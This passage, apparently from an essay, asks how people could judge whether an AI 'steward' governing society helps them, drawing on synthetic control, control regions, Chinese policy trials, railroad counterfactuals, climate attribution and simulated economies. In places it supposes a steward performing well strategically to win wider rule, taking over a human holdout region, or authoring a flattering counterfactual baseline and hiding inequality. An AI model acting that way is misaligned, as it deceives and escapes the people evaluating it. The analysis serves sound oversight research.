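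Schularick and his coauthors estimated the counterfactual in several ways, including synthetic control. Another method first predicts how likely each country was to get a populist in a given year, then gives more weight to countries that seemed likely to get one and didn't. This helps if populists tend to win power in troubled times. In the regressions in Schularick's slides on the study, growth was 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points a year lower after a populist took office, which adds up to 10 to 14 percent over 15 years.

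This is a large loss, but in the simplest of those regressions, whether a populist had come to power explains only 0.4 percent of the variation in yearly growth. Nobody living through one populist's term could have detected such an effect from the growth figures alone. It can be detected across dozens of countries because their good and bad luck partly cancels out.

Averaging doesn't help if the label depends on results. Magud (2026) objects that the study classifies leaders as populists largely because other writers do. If scholars are quicker to call a leader populist after the economy collapses, populists will look worse than they were, just as "benevolent" autocrats look better. Magud instead uses an index based on politicians' speeches. A study of stewards would likewise need to decide which governments count as AI-run without looking at how they turned out.

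### How voters give credit

Voters have to make the same judgement, usually with less time and no regressions. If N is growth at home and W is growth in the rest of the world, we can write the support a government gains from the economy as

gain = a × (N − W) + b × W

A voter who credits the government only for doing better than other countries has b = 0. A voter who ignores other countries has b = a, because the formula then reduces to a × N.

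In a 2009 study of 268 elections held between 1978 and 1999, the economist Andrew Leigh found that voters rewarded governments for outperforming the world economy, but also for being in office during a global boom, which few national governments can have caused. In 2012 the political scientists Mark Kayser and Michael Peress found that growth relative to other countries mattered considerably more to voters than growth that the countries shared. So voters partly benchmark their governments against other countries, perhaps without meaning to. Kayser and Peress suggest that voters get much of this comparison from news reports, which give bad figures more attention when other countries are doing well.

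People living under a world steward would have no foreign economy to compare theirs with. N and W would be equal, so the first term would always be zero and only b × W would remain. The steward would then gain support whenever the world economy grew. It might deserve that support, since a world steward could cause a world boom. But people would be giving it out of the same habit that leads voters today to credit presidents for booms those presidents did not cause.

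### If there is only one steward

An AI steward might affect growth far more than any human leader has. If a country's growth were 5 points a year higher during twenty years under a steward, after Easterly and Pennings's adjustment for other leaders, ψ would be about 0.57 with the values used above. The steward's estimated contribution would be 2.9 points a year, with a range from about 1 to 5. That would put it among the best leaders on record, even assuming that stewards differ from one another no more than human leaders do.

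That assumption may well be wrong for an AI, and it matters most when the record is short or less impressive. Under it, a steward with five years at 2 points above normal gets credit for about 0.6 points a year. If stewards' effects instead have a standard deviation of 10 points, ψ rises to 0.95 and the credit for the same record roughly triples, to about 1.9 points a year. Easterly and Pennings could estimate how much human leaders differ because they had data on more than a thousand of them. With only one steward, an analyst could not estimate how much stewards differ and would have to choose a value.

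Timing makes even a large effect hard to credit to an AI steward. The leaders who died of heart attacks did so in good years and bad, so other causes of growth tended to cancel out across the 57 cases. A single handover allows no such averaging, and it would probably follow a crisis or a leap in AI's abilities, either of which could itself affect growth. A 5-point rise in growth would then show that something important had changed, but the steward would be only one possible cause.

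Shuffling terms would be useless for a single steward that replaced a single human government. There are only two possible orders, so a random shuffle would reproduce the real one half the time. More stewards would help, but the test measures differences between leaders. If fifty countries installed copies of the same model, the test might show no difference between their stewards even if the AI had doubled everyone's income.

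The populism study is a better model for that situation, because it compares countries that had a certain kind of leader with countries that didn't. If fifty countries handed power to AI stewards in different years, while many similar countries had the same AI tools but kept governing themselves, economists could probably estimate the average effect of stewardship on growth reasonably well. They would still have trouble saying whether any particular country's steward had been good for it.

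## Keeping part of humanity as a control group

Economists could learn a lot by comparing fifty countries that had stewards with many similar ones that did not. People planning a handover could create such a comparison on purpose, by making some regions wait for the steward or by excluding one region permanently.

| Design | What planners assign | When they compare outcomes | What they can learn |
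|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered handover | The date on which each region gets the steward | After each wave, until the last region hands over | The average effect of the steward's early years |
| Random choice of regions | Which regions get the steward at all | At dates fixed in advance, such as ten and twenty years | The average effect of putting a region under the steward while others govern themselves |
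| Permanent human region | One region that never gets the steward | For as long as the region lasts | What the steward would have done for that region, under an extra assumption |

A staggered handover is probably the easiest design to win support for, since every region eventually gets the steward. Suppose ten regions hand over one at a time, every two years, in an order set by lottery. After each of the first nine handovers, an analyst can compare the newest steward region with the regions still waiting. That gives nine estimates of the steward's effect in its first two years. But the 18-year effect can be estimated only by comparing the first region with the last. Once the last region switches, no region is left to compare against for the forty-year effect.

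Regions that have already switched to the steward make poor controls. If the steward adds one point a year to the score of every region it governs, a region gains two points in its first two years, and a region that switched a decade earlier gains two points over the same period. Comparing their gains gives an effect of zero. People in regions still waiting to switch may also behave differently because they expect the steward. A town that expects it in four years may put off building a hospital, which would make the steward look better than it is.

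Choosing the steward's regions at random would allow a longer comparison, and whether a region got a steward would no longer depend on whether it wanted one. The main difficulty is the small number of regions. With six, there are 20 ways to choose three for the steward, so even the most extreme result would arise by chance 1 time in 20. If twenty-year changes in the score normally vary between regions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two groups of three has a standard error of 10 × √(1/3 + 1/3), or about 8 points, so a true effect of 15 points could easily go undetected.

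With a hundred regions on each side, the standard error falls to 1.4 points. But small regions trade more with their neighbours and lose more residents to them, so the two groups would affect each other more. And if every steward is a copy of the same model, all hundred stewards could share one hidden flaw.

### Choosing regions by matching

Abadie and Zhao (2022), in *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design*, argue that a lottery can work badly with so few units. Their example is a ride-sharing company that wants to test higher pay. If it raises pay for half the drivers in a city, they will work longer and take customers from the rest, so the company has to raise pay across whole cities, and perhaps in only one. Choosing at random gives the right answer on average across all possible draws, but the company makes only one draw, which may pick a city very unlike the others.

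For example, four equally populous regions might score 40, 60, 70 and 90. There are six ways to pick two of them for the steward. In two of these, the regions scoring 40 and 90 form one group and those scoring 60 and 70 form the other, so both groups average 65. In the other four, the group averages start out 20 or 30 points apart.

Abadie and Zhao would choose the groups deliberately. Each region j gets a weight w_j in the steward group and a weight v_j in the human group, and at least one of the two must be zero. No weight can be negative, and each group's weights sum to one. If X_j stands for the region's characteristics before the handover and X̄ for the average over everyone, the planners choose weights that minimise

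‖X̄ − Σ_j w_j X_j‖² + ‖X̄ − Σ_j v_j X_j‖²

This makes both groups resemble humanity as a whole. Swapping the groups leaves the total unchanged, so a coin toss can still decide which group gets the steward. A very poor region and a very rich one may not respond to a steward, on average, as two middling regions would, so Abadie and Zhao also suggest grouping similar regions into clusters and giving the steward to at least one region in each.

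In *Synthetic Design*, Doudchenko, Khosravi and colleagues (2021) instead look for regions that the others can match closely, whether or not those regions represent the whole population. In simulations based on unemployment in American states, this gave smaller errors than random assignment. The method seems less suitable for a steward, because the regions easiest to match are probably fairly ordinary, and a precise estimate for them might be a bad guide to a steward's effect in the poorest countries.

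To judge whether a gap between the groups is real, Abadie and Zhao set aside some "blank periods" before the experiment and don't use them to choose the weights. Gaps in those periods show how far the groups drift apart without treatment. In one of their simulations, with five blank periods and five experimental ones, the average gap was larger in the experimental periods than in any other set of five. There are 252 ways to pick five periods out of ten, so the p-value was 1/252, or about 0.004. The exact version of this test assumes that the forces acting on the regions behave much the same in the experimental periods as in the blank ones, which is doubtful for the years just after AI becomes able to govern.

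### One human region and no others

If nearly everyone wants the steward, there may be only one region left to compare. Tian, Lee and Panchenko (2024), in *Synthetic Controls with Multiple Outcomes*, show how to estimate an effect for a single untreated unit when all the others are treated. The analyst builds a synthetic version of the human region from the steward's regions, with weights w_j that match it before the handover. Then

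effect in year t = Σ_j w_j Y_jt − Y_1t

where Y_1t is the human region's outcome. If the mixture scores 90 and the human region scores 84, the estimate is that the steward would have added 6 points there.

Ordinary synthetic control allows the effect to vary from place to place in any way, because the missing number is an outcome without treatment. Here, the missing number is how the human region would have done under the steward. The analyst therefore has to predict the steward's effect in a place it never governed. Tian and colleagues assume that this effect depends on the same characteristics that determine a region's outcomes without treatment:

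τ_it = α_t + Z_i β_t + μ_i γ_t

τ_it is the effect on region i in year t, Z_i stands for characteristics the analyst can observe, and μ_i for ones she can't. The other terms can change over time but are the same for every region.

This assumption is weaker than assuming the steward has the same effect everywhere, but it could still easily be wrong. Trust in AI may have had no influence on how well a region did before the handover, yet matter a great deal under the steward. Suppose the steward adds 6 points where people trust it and takes away 4 where they don't, and the human region stayed out because its people distrust AI. The estimated effect for the human region would then be +6, when the true effect is −4.

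The estimate also applies only to the human region. An analyst trying to work out whether the steward's own regions gained would have only the human region in the donor pool.

More encouragingly, Tian and colleagues find that when records are short, matching on several related outcomes helps in much the same way as matching on more years. Under their assumptions, the bias shrinks in line with 1/√(KT), where K is the number of outcomes and T the number of years before treatment. They matched West Germany on nine economic measures from the single year 1989, and the resulting mixture closely followed West Germany's income over the previous thirty years. This could help in judging a steward, since people may have governed themselves with powerful AI for only a few years before the handover.

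### When the steward affects its neighbours

These comparisons are simplest if the steward has no effect outside its own regions, which is very unlikely for an AI capable of governing. In the earlier example, the steward's region scored 80 and its synthetic version scored 72, so the estimated effect was 8. Suppose the steward's inventions had raised both donors by 4. Without the steward the mixture would have scored 68, so the true effect is 12. If the region had instead drained both donors of doctors and investment and lowered their scores by 6, the mixture would have scored 78 without the steward, and the true effect is 2. In general,

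true effect = estimated effect + Σ_j w_j s_j

where s_j is the steward's effect on donor j. If it had drained both donors by 10 points, it would have lowered its own region's score by 2 while appearing to raise it by 8.

One remedy is to drop the affected donors. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) sets out when pre-treatment data are enough to predict an unaffected donor's later values, which makes it possible to detect affected donors. It also bounds the bias from dropping a good donor or keeping a bad one. A sudden advance in AI could complicate detection, because donors might depart from their old patterns even if the steward had no effect on them.

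Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, keep the affected donors and build a synthetic version of each of them too. Suppose donor A has a weight of 0.5 in the synthetic region, the region has a weight of 0.4 in synthetic A, and the steward affects nobody else. The estimated effects are 8 on the region and 0 on A. If the true effects are e on the region and s on A, then

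8 = e − 0.5s

0 = s − 0.4e

The solution is e = 10 and s = 4. Donor A seemed unaffected only because the steward had also raised the score of its synthetic version. Di Stefano and Mellace apply this to German reunification, where spillovers probably harmed Austria, which is also the largest part of Abadie's synthetic West Germany. Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, estimate direct effects and spillovers together and find evidence of spillovers from California's tobacco programme.

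These corrections need some places that the steward doesn't affect. If it raised every region's score by an extra 5 points, including the human region's, the gaps between regions would stay the same, so comparing them couldn't reveal the gain. Life in a human region would also differ from life in a world without a steward, because a neighboring steward might keep the peace for the people there or frighten them into spending heavily on weapons.

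### Who would live in the human region

If people can move freely, the human region will change in ways that have little to do with how well it is governed. Suppose nine-tenths of its residents would live to 82 on average and the sickest tenth to 62, for an overall average of 80. If the sickest tenth move away to get the steward's medical care, life expectancy in the human region rises to 82, even though no one who stayed lives any longer. People who dislike being ruled by an AI would move the other way, and they may be unusual in other respects too.

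Analysts can reduce the bias from migration by counting everyone under the region where they lived on the day of assignment, just as drug trials keep patients who stop taking their pills in their original group. But if a third of the human region's residents leave, its average will partly reflect life under the steward, and the comparison will usually understate the steward's effect. Closing the border would prevent this, but it would trap people who want to leave.

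Even an accurate regional estimate may not predict what the steward would do for the whole world. In the example where it drained its neighbours, its own region gained 2 points while the two donors lost 6 each. If it ruled all three regions, it would have no neighbours to drain, so the regional result could be too high. The result could also be too low, because a regional trial would miss benefits that might appear only at world scale, such as an end to arms races.

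### What happened when China tested policies locally

China has long tested policies in a few places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) covers 633 of these trials from 1980 to 2020. In 80.7 percent of them, the test areas were richer on average than the areas left out, even though the agency that guides many trials wanted a balanced sample.

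Politics explains some of this. When a new minister had previously worked in a province, the ministry assigned 28.8 percent more trials there. Cities ran more trials when their leaders had better prospects of promotion, and fewer after social unrest. Sites were closer to representative when the central government assigned them than when local governments could volunteer.

Local officials also tried harder during trials, spending about 5 percent more in the policy's budget area. This extra spending didn't appear in other places when the policy went national. The central government failed to allow for such advantages. If a trial county's income from land doubled for reasons unrelated to the policy, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national.

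Wang and Yang estimate that policies' effects on local growth were 74 percent smaller outside the trial sites after national adoption, or 85 percent smaller once they accounted for site selection and officials' career incentives. One trial let provinces deal directly with county governments over money, bypassing the prefectures in between. Richer counties, which tended to join first, gained from it, but poorer ones did worse. Wang and Yang project that extending it nationwide would have had about zero net effect.

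A trial of an AI steward would probably have similar problems. The first region would tend to be rich and orderly, and the people who arranged the trial would want it to succeed. Choosing the region by lottery could remove the selection bias, but not the extra effort that they and the steward would put in. A steward that wanted to govern everyone would have a strong reason to do its best work while everyone else was still deciding whether to accept it. If an estimated effect of 8 points shrank by 74 percent, only about 2 would remain. A steward's effect might shrink by much more or much less, but the Chinese trials give good reason to expect some shrinkage.

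### Games with AI-designed rules

Researchers at Google DeepMind have compared AI-designed rules with human alternatives in online games played for real money. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes the first game, in which groups of four players received coins in each of ten rounds. They could keep the coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before a rule divided it among the players. One player got 10 coins a round and the others got between 2 and 10. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained an AI to find a rule that these simulated players would vote for. Real players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to play again.

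The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of the vote against equal shares and 60.8 percent against paying players in proportion to the amount they put in. It won only 54.5 percent against paying players according to the fraction of their coins they put in, and it had no clear advantage over that rule when starting coins were most unequal.

Koster and colleagues also tested the AI against human referees. They trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 63.3 percent preferred the AI's rule. The referees had given too little to poorer players who contributed a large share of what they had. The AI clearly won, but it had trained on much more data than the referees, who had no AI to help them.

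A later experiment comes closer to testing what people can do with AI's help. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave groups of four a shared pool of 200 units. In each of up to 40 rounds, an allocator handed out resources from the pool, and players chose how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they returned grew by 40 percent, but the pool could never exceed 200 or recover from zero. With equal allocations, only 5 percent of games finished with all four players active. When the allocator gave out resources in proportion to what each player had last returned, no games did, because anyone who returned nothing received nothing for the rest of the game.

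With an AI allocator, 65 percent of games lasted to the end, and 55 percent of those still had all four players active. Players' total earnings were about 150 percent higher than under the best of the researchers' rules. The AI usually stopped giving to players who returned nothing, but only for about one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full.

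The researchers then wrote a simple rule based on what the AI did. The rule rewarded players in proportion to what they returned until the pool was almost full, and then shared more equally. In Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, the preprint of the same work, players earned about as much under this rule as under the AI. They later earned somewhat more under a retrained AI, but less equally, and they still preferred the simple rule. So the AI was far better than the researchers' first rules but at most slightly better than the rule they wrote after studying it. This supports using a human-led baseline, since people can sometimes get most of an AI's benefit by learning from it.

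Governing is very different from either game. The researchers fixed the rules and the quantity to maximise, and the AI couldn't hide the results or stay in power after the last round. Each game lasted roughly half an hour or less, too short to reveal slow harms such as people forgetting how to govern. The simulated players also predicted real players' behaviour very closely, but nobody has simulated a whole society as accurately. Koster and colleagues say that their redistribution results do not support "AI government".

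### The case against a control region, and the way back

If the steward improves people's lives, keeping a control region denies that benefit to the people who live there for the sake of an estimate. If it would prevent one death per thousand people each year, keeping it out of a region of 50 million would result in 50,000 more deaths a year. This objection was weaker in the streptomycin trial because Britain had very little of the drug, and most patients would have gone without it anyway. Copying an AI steward would probably be cheap, so scarcity would be a much weaker justification for withholding it.

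Planners could share the steward's medicines with the human region. That would save many lives, but by improving the region's outcomes it would also hide part of the steward's effect. The comparison would still be useful because the remaining gap would measure what the steward's rule adds beyond its inventions. It would also help if adults could choose whether to live in the human region and could vote regularly on whether to keep it, though their children would have no say in where they were born.

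People who care most about self-determination see the objection differently. They think the people living under the steward are the ones who have lost something important, and that a lottery placing people under the steward against their will would be at least as hard to justify as one that left people without it.

A human region also gives humanity a way to recover if the steward governs badly. Its people would still know how to run hospitals, courts and power grids after people elsewhere had forgotten. They might also develop better policies. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, find that tighter central control in China after 2013 reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost. A single steward governing everyone might similarly suppress local variation.

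This way back could still fail. A region that depends on the steward for electricity or software could not hold out for long, and even an independent one might be unable to stop a hostile steward from taking it over. Its people would also need years to help eight billion others relearn how to govern. A region meant mainly to preserve a way back should therefore be large and self-sufficient, even if that makes it unlike the rest of the world and less useful as a control group.

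## Modelling a world without the steward

If a steward governs every region, there is no region without it to use as a comparison. An analyst can still model the world, remove the steward from the model, and see how the modelled people fare. Economic historians and climate scientists both estimate effects this way, because they have only one nineteenth-century America and one climate to study.

### America in 1890 without railroads

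American railroads took most of the freight from canals and rivers, and cities with good rail connections boomed. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, pointed out that a small price advantage could have caused both, though many historians at the time thought railroads had made the country's economic growth possible. If rail saved a Chicago merchant two cents a bushel on wheat, his profit might rise by 22 percent, so he would certainly switch, but the country would gain only $3.3 million a year. An AI could similarly take over nearly every important decision by being slightly better at each, without making people much better off.

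Fogel therefore asked what it would have cost to move the same goods between the same places without railroads. He called the extra cost the social saving, which Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, writes as

social saving = (unit cost without the innovation − unit cost with it) × quantity used with it

The first calculation covered wheat, corn, beef and pork going from the big Midwestern markets to cities in the East and South in 1890. With wagons as the only alternative, the loss would have been more than a third of gross national product (GNP), since a wagon cost about 25 cents per ton-mile and a train less than one. But all the big Midwestern markets were on navigable water, and boats charged less per ton-mile than trains did. On those rates alone, water would have been $38 million cheaper. Fogel then added the costs that the rates left out:

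| Extra cost of using water instead of rail | $ million |
|---|---|
| Difference in freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost on the way | 6 |
| Moving cargo between vessels | 16 |
| Holding larger stocks | 48 |
| Wagon trips to cities away from water | 20 |
| Canals and river works paid for by taxes | 18 |
| **Total** | **70** |

Fogel included the figure for larger stocks to answer the usual objection that boats were slow and the water routes closed for five months a year. He reasoned that cities could have coped by storing more food, so he priced the delay as the interest and storage costs on half a year's shipments. The total of $70 million was about 0.6 percent of a GNP of $12 billion.

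### Canals that nobody dug

In a book two years later, Fogel added the trips from farms to the Midwestern markets. Railroads mattered more for these trips, because without them many farmers would have faced long journeys by wagon. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, report that he put the loss for all farm freight at no more than 2.7 percent of GNP.

He also argued that people without railroads would have improved their other transport. He studied maps of the terrain and laid out 37 extra canals, 5,000 miles in all, that he thought would have been worth building, and he assumed that more country roads would have been improved. According to Leunig, such adjustments cut the loss on the farm-to-market trips to as little as 0.8 percent of GNP.

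Donaldson and Hornbeck tested this with county records and modern computers. They calculated the cheapest routes between counties with and without railroads, and estimated how much a county's farmland rose in value as its access to markets improved. Removing the railroads would have cut the value of American farmland by 63.5 percent, equivalent to losing 3.4 percent of GNP every year. Fogel's canals would have recovered only 13 percent of the loss, because they came close to far fewer farms than the dense rail network. Better roads would have recovered about 20 percent. Swisher (2017), in *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*, uses a model to predict which canals people would have built, instead of drawing them by hand.

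Other critics thought Fogel had missed the railroads' largest benefits. Leunig describes Paul David's argument that the true gain might be ten times as large, because cheap transport let other industries grow and cut their own costs. David gave no examples, but Leunig suggests the mail-order company Sears, which could hardly have run its business by canal. A later study of manufacturing, summarised by the think tank ITIF (2020), concluded that American output in 1890 would have been 24.8 percent lower without railroads.

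Economists have studied the railroads' contribution for sixty years, with good records of shipments and their costs, and their estimates still range from a few percent to a quarter of the economy. A steward would be much harder to remove from a model than a railroad. Deleting it and leaving its hospitals and power grids with nobody in charge would be like Fogel's wagon estimate, because it omits the administrators and AI tools that people would have had instead. But a modeller who only prices replacements for the steward's services could miss industries that grew up because of them. The first approach would overstate the steward's contribution and the second could understate it, so neither Fogel's low figure nor the high one is a safe default.

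### One planet, simulated twice

Climate scientists use models to estimate how much human emissions have raised the chance of a particular kind of weather. They simulate the climate many times with the emissions and many times without, and count how often the temperature passes some threshold. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines the fraction of attributable risk as

FAR = 1 − P0/P1

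where P1 is the chance of passing the threshold with human emissions and P0 is the chance without them. If an extremely hot summer occurs in 40 of 1,000 simulated years with emissions and in 10 of 1,000 without, the fraction is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75. Emissions then account for three quarters of the risk of such a summer. They don't account for three quarters of the heat in any one summer, which is a different quantity.

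Stott, Stone and Allen (2004), in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, applied this to a summer temperature that Europe exceeded only in 2003 since records began in 1851. They were more than 90 percent confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk of exceeding it, which corresponds to a fraction of at least 0.5.

The same calculation could in principle measure the prevention of a rare disaster, which comparison countries almost never reveal. Suppose the chance of a major war is 2 percent a decade without a steward and 0.5 percent with one. If we treat the steward's absence as the cause of war, the calculation gives 1 − 0.005/0.02 = 0.75, so the steward would have removed three quarters of the risk.

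People have good reasons to trust climate models with this kind of question. The models rest on physics that scientists can check in a laboratory, such as how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, and that physics stays the same when emissions rise. Scientists can also test whole models against real events. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen and his colleagues predicted that the world would cool by about half a degree Celsius, and it did. Trust still varies with the kind of weather. Claims Journal's *Scientists Affirm Climate Change Fuels Extreme Weather* (2026) quotes a US National Academies report that found climate change has "a direct and well-understood impact" on extreme heat and rainfall. A condensed version of the report, VX News' *Attribution of Extreme Weather and Climate Events and Their Impacts* (2026), puts severe convective storms at the bottom of the report's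 rankings.

A modeller can rerun a simulated society as easily as a simulated climate, but nobody has equations for voters or generals that held in 1850 and will hold in 2050. The economist Robert Lucas also warned in 1976 that a pattern estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. Economists call this the Lucas critique. For example, if a steward never lets anyone go hungry, families may stop saving for bad years. A model fitted to those families would predict widespread hunger in a world without the steward, even though families who had never had a steward would have kept their savings.

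### Tax policy in simulated economies

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid the Lucas critique in *The AI Economist* by letting simulated people learn new behaviour as the rules change. In their main economy, four or ten software agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses over ten tax years. An AI planner sets the tax rates, and planner and agents both learn by trial and error. *The AI Economist* compares the planner mainly with the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which calculates the best tax rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly earnings respond to tax.

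In a very simple economy that satisfies the Saez formula's assumptions, the planner found nearly the same tax rates as the formula. In the larger economy with four agents, the planner beat the formula by 8 percent on a measure of welfare that gives extra weight to low earners, and by 12 percent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 percent and 8.6 percent. The planner did better partly because the formula ignores how agents affect one another. A higher tax rate led the best builder to buy less wood and stone, so poorer agents earned less.

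Zheng and colleagues write that their results aren't ready for use in real policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on agents having no responses outside the model. Nobody in this economy can emigrate or vote the planner out. Learning agents therefore only partly answer the Lucas critique, because they can adapt only in ways the modeller thought of.

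Whether an AI planner outperforms the Saez tax formula varies between simulators. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small language model played 100 workers with skills based on American census data. An AI planner raised welfare by 93 percent compared with the actual US tax schedule, but a Saez-style schedule raised it by 114 percent. In *TaxAgent* (2025), the AI planner beat the Saez formula.

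These results depend partly on how hard each team worked on the alternative. Karten and colleagues found their Saez-style schedule by searching for improvements on the AI's schedule, which gave the Saez-style schedule a large advantage. If they had compared the AI's schedule only with the US tax schedule, its 93 percent would have looked like a great success. A modeller who spends months on a steward's policies and an afternoon on the human alternative will probably find that the steward wins.

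### Fishing communities with and without laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studied whether communities of AI agents do better when they can make laws. Five agents, all played by the same language model, share a fishery for up to twelve rounds. The fish left in the lake double each round, up to the lake's capacity, and an agent that can't cover its needs drops out permanently. In the ungoverned version, the agents can only talk. In the governed version, they write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the laws that pass are binding.

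Rehm used eight language models with five random seeds each, where a seed is a number that fixes a program's random draws. Every ungoverned run had a governed partner with the same model and seed, which gave 40 pairs for each level of scarcity. Each pair came close to showing the same community with and without governance, a comparison that is never available for a real civilisation.

When fish were plentiful, 52.5 percent of communities without laws and 75 percent of those with laws lasted all twelve rounds with nobody starving. In 12 pairs only the community with laws succeeded, and in 3 only the one without laws did. This difference has a p-value of 0.035, which rises to 0.211 after correcting for the six tests Rehm ran, so the benefit may well be luck. Laws made no significant difference when fish were scarce. With barely enough fish for everyone, 5 percent of communities succeeded whether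 or not they had laws. With too few fish, 2.5 percent succeeded with laws and none without. When fish were plentiful, laws helped in five of the eight models and hurt in one.

The version closest to a steward let one agent pass laws without a vote. Under the worst scarcity, 15 percent of these communities succeeded, compared with 2.5 percent under majority voting, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either. Of the communities that kept voting but had more time to reason, 27.5 percent succeeded. That is mild evidence for helping a community think better before giving anyone sole power, but the comparison is between 11 successes and 6, and the sole rulers passed far fewer laws than the communities that reasoned longer.

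### What turns a simulation into a causal claim

A simulated society can look very realistic and still not show what caused what. Goyal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, make this point about simulated online communities, which researchers use to try out rules for moderators. They want a modeller to define the intervention and the outcome precisely, then run the same scenario with and without the intervention many times. They also separate two questions, using a framework from climate attribution. If p1 is the chance of the outcome with the cause present and p0 the chance without it, then under certain assumptions

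probability of necessity = 1 − p0/p1

probability of sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0)

The first formula is the same as the fraction of attributable risk. It gives the chance that an observed outcome would not have happened without the cause. The second gives the chance that adding the cause would have produced the outcome in a case that had neither.

In their example, a bot replies to the first rude message in a discussion. Severe harassment occurs at the end of 30 percent of discussions without the bot and 8 percent with it. If the bot's absence is the cause, the probability of necessity is 1 − 0.08/0.30, or 73 percent, so the bot would have prevented most of the harassment cases that occurred without it. The probability of sufficiency is only 24 percent, so most discussions that stayed civil with the bot would have stayed civil without it.

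For the steward and the war, the two figures are much further apart. Necessity is 75 percent, but sufficiency is 1 − 0.98/0.995, or about 1.5 percent. The steward could truthfully say that it had removed three quarters of the risk of war, even though 98.5 percent of peaceful decades under the steward would have been peaceful without it.

The formulas assume exogeneity, meaning that nothing affecting the outcome also determines whether the cause is present. A handover prompted by a crisis would violate this assumption, because the crisis would also affect the outcome. In a simulation, the researcher decides whether the steward is present, and can start the runs with and without it in the same crisis so that any ordinary recovery appears in both. This is a big advantage over trend lines and comparison countries, provided that simulated crises fade the way real ones do.

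The other assumption is monotonicity, which means that the cause never helps in some cases and hurts in others. Rehm's fisheries may break it, since three communities succeeded only without laws. If we treat the lack of laws as the cause of failure, the formula gives a necessity of 1 − 0.25/0.475, or 47 percent. Counting pairs directly gives 63 percent, since 12 of the 19 communities that failed without laws succeeded with them. Goyal and colleagues explain that the formula gives only a lower bound when monotonicity fails. The higher figure is doubtful too. If the paired runs were independent, we would expect about 14 communities to succeed only with laws and about 5 only without them. The actual counts of 12 and 3 are fairly close to that, so matching the seeds may not have held much constant.

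Even a flawless calculation describes only the simulated world, and Goyal and colleagues call such estimates "simulator-conditional". They consider a simulator good enough if its p0 and p1 are close to the real ones. Researchers can check this for online communities because sites such as Reddit have banned some groups and not others. If a steward governs everyone, people could compare the simulated results under the steward with real ones, but they would have no real results for a world without it.

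### The steward as author of its own baseline

After twenty years in power, a steward would probably have the best available model of the world without it, because it would hold the records and the computing power, and human modellers might be badly out of practice. People who wanted to know how they would have done alone would naturally ask the steward, and so would be judging it against a baseline it had written.

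The answer could be badly wrong even if nobody lied. In one of Rehm's tests, agents facing severe scarcity voted on a law that would remove them from their own community. They accepted it 91 percent of the time when an added sentence appealed to their duty to the community, and 2.5 percent of the time when the sentence appealed to self-interest. A model of humanity would contain thousands of similarly small choices, such as how well people cooperate or how soon they learn from a disaster. Slight pessimism in each could produce a ruined world, even if every choice looked reasonable on its own. A steward that took power because it thought people governed badly would probably make those pessimistic choices sincerely. Its best data would also come from people who had lived under it for years, which is the situation Lucas warned about.

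In discussing the ethics of their own work, Zheng and colleagues write that someone could manipulate a future, larger AI Economist to increase inequality and hide this behind the results of an AI system. A steward could do this even more easily, because it would be both the planner and the owner of the simulator.

The steward's defenders could reply that drug companies run trials of their own drugs, and we still learn from them. The comparison is reasonable, but a drug trial includes untreated patients whose records a regulator can request, and no such records exist for people in a world that never existed. The steward's estimate might still be the most accurate one available, so it would be foolish to ignore it, but it shouldn't be the only one.

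### Rival models, past events and open code

The obvious remedy is for several teams to build models independently, as climate scientists do. Disagreement between the teams would at least show how uncertain the baseline is. Agreement is harder to interpret, because teams that rely on copies of the same AI, or on data the steward supplies, are likely to make the same mistakes.

Teams could also test their models on the past, for example by predicting how a country fared after a change of government, using only what people knew beforehand. The answer may already be in an AI's training data, so the fairest tests use events that took place after that data ends. If a human region exists, predicting its results each year would be a particularly good test, although those results would also reflect the steward's influence from outside. Goyal and colleagues suggest testing only whether a simulator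 ranks policies in the right order, which may be an easier standard to meet.

Past events provide very little evidence about how likely rare disasters are. In one model, the chance of nuclear war without a steward might be 1 percent a year, and in another 0.1 percent. The probability of eighty years without a nuclear war is about 45 percent in the first model and 92 percent in the second, so the historical record is only about twice as likely under the second. Over the next twenty years, the first model implies an 18 percent chance of nuclear war and the second a 2 percent chance. The credit a steward deserves for keeping the peace could therefore differ ninefold depending on which model is used.

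Zheng and colleagues want any policy based on economic simulations to rest on code that outsiders can inspect. Inspection would expose crude tricks, such as a line that makes harvests fail whenever people are in charge. But if neural networks simulate the people, much of the model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading them. Critics would have to run the model, vary its assumptions and see how much the result changes. Donaldson and Hornbeck could do this with Fogel's estimate half a century later because he had drawn his canals on a map and listed his costs. To test a steward's model this way, people would need computers and experts that the steward doesn't control.

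## How a pessimistic baseline flatters a steward

Suppose an index of human welfare stands at 100 at the handover and at 150 twenty years later. Forecasters had expected it to reach only 110 under human government, so the steward gets credit for a gain of 40 points. But if the index would have reached 170 under human government, the steward has left people 20 points worse off.

The error in the credit is exactly the size of the error in the forecast:

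credit = true effect + (true counterfactual − forecast)

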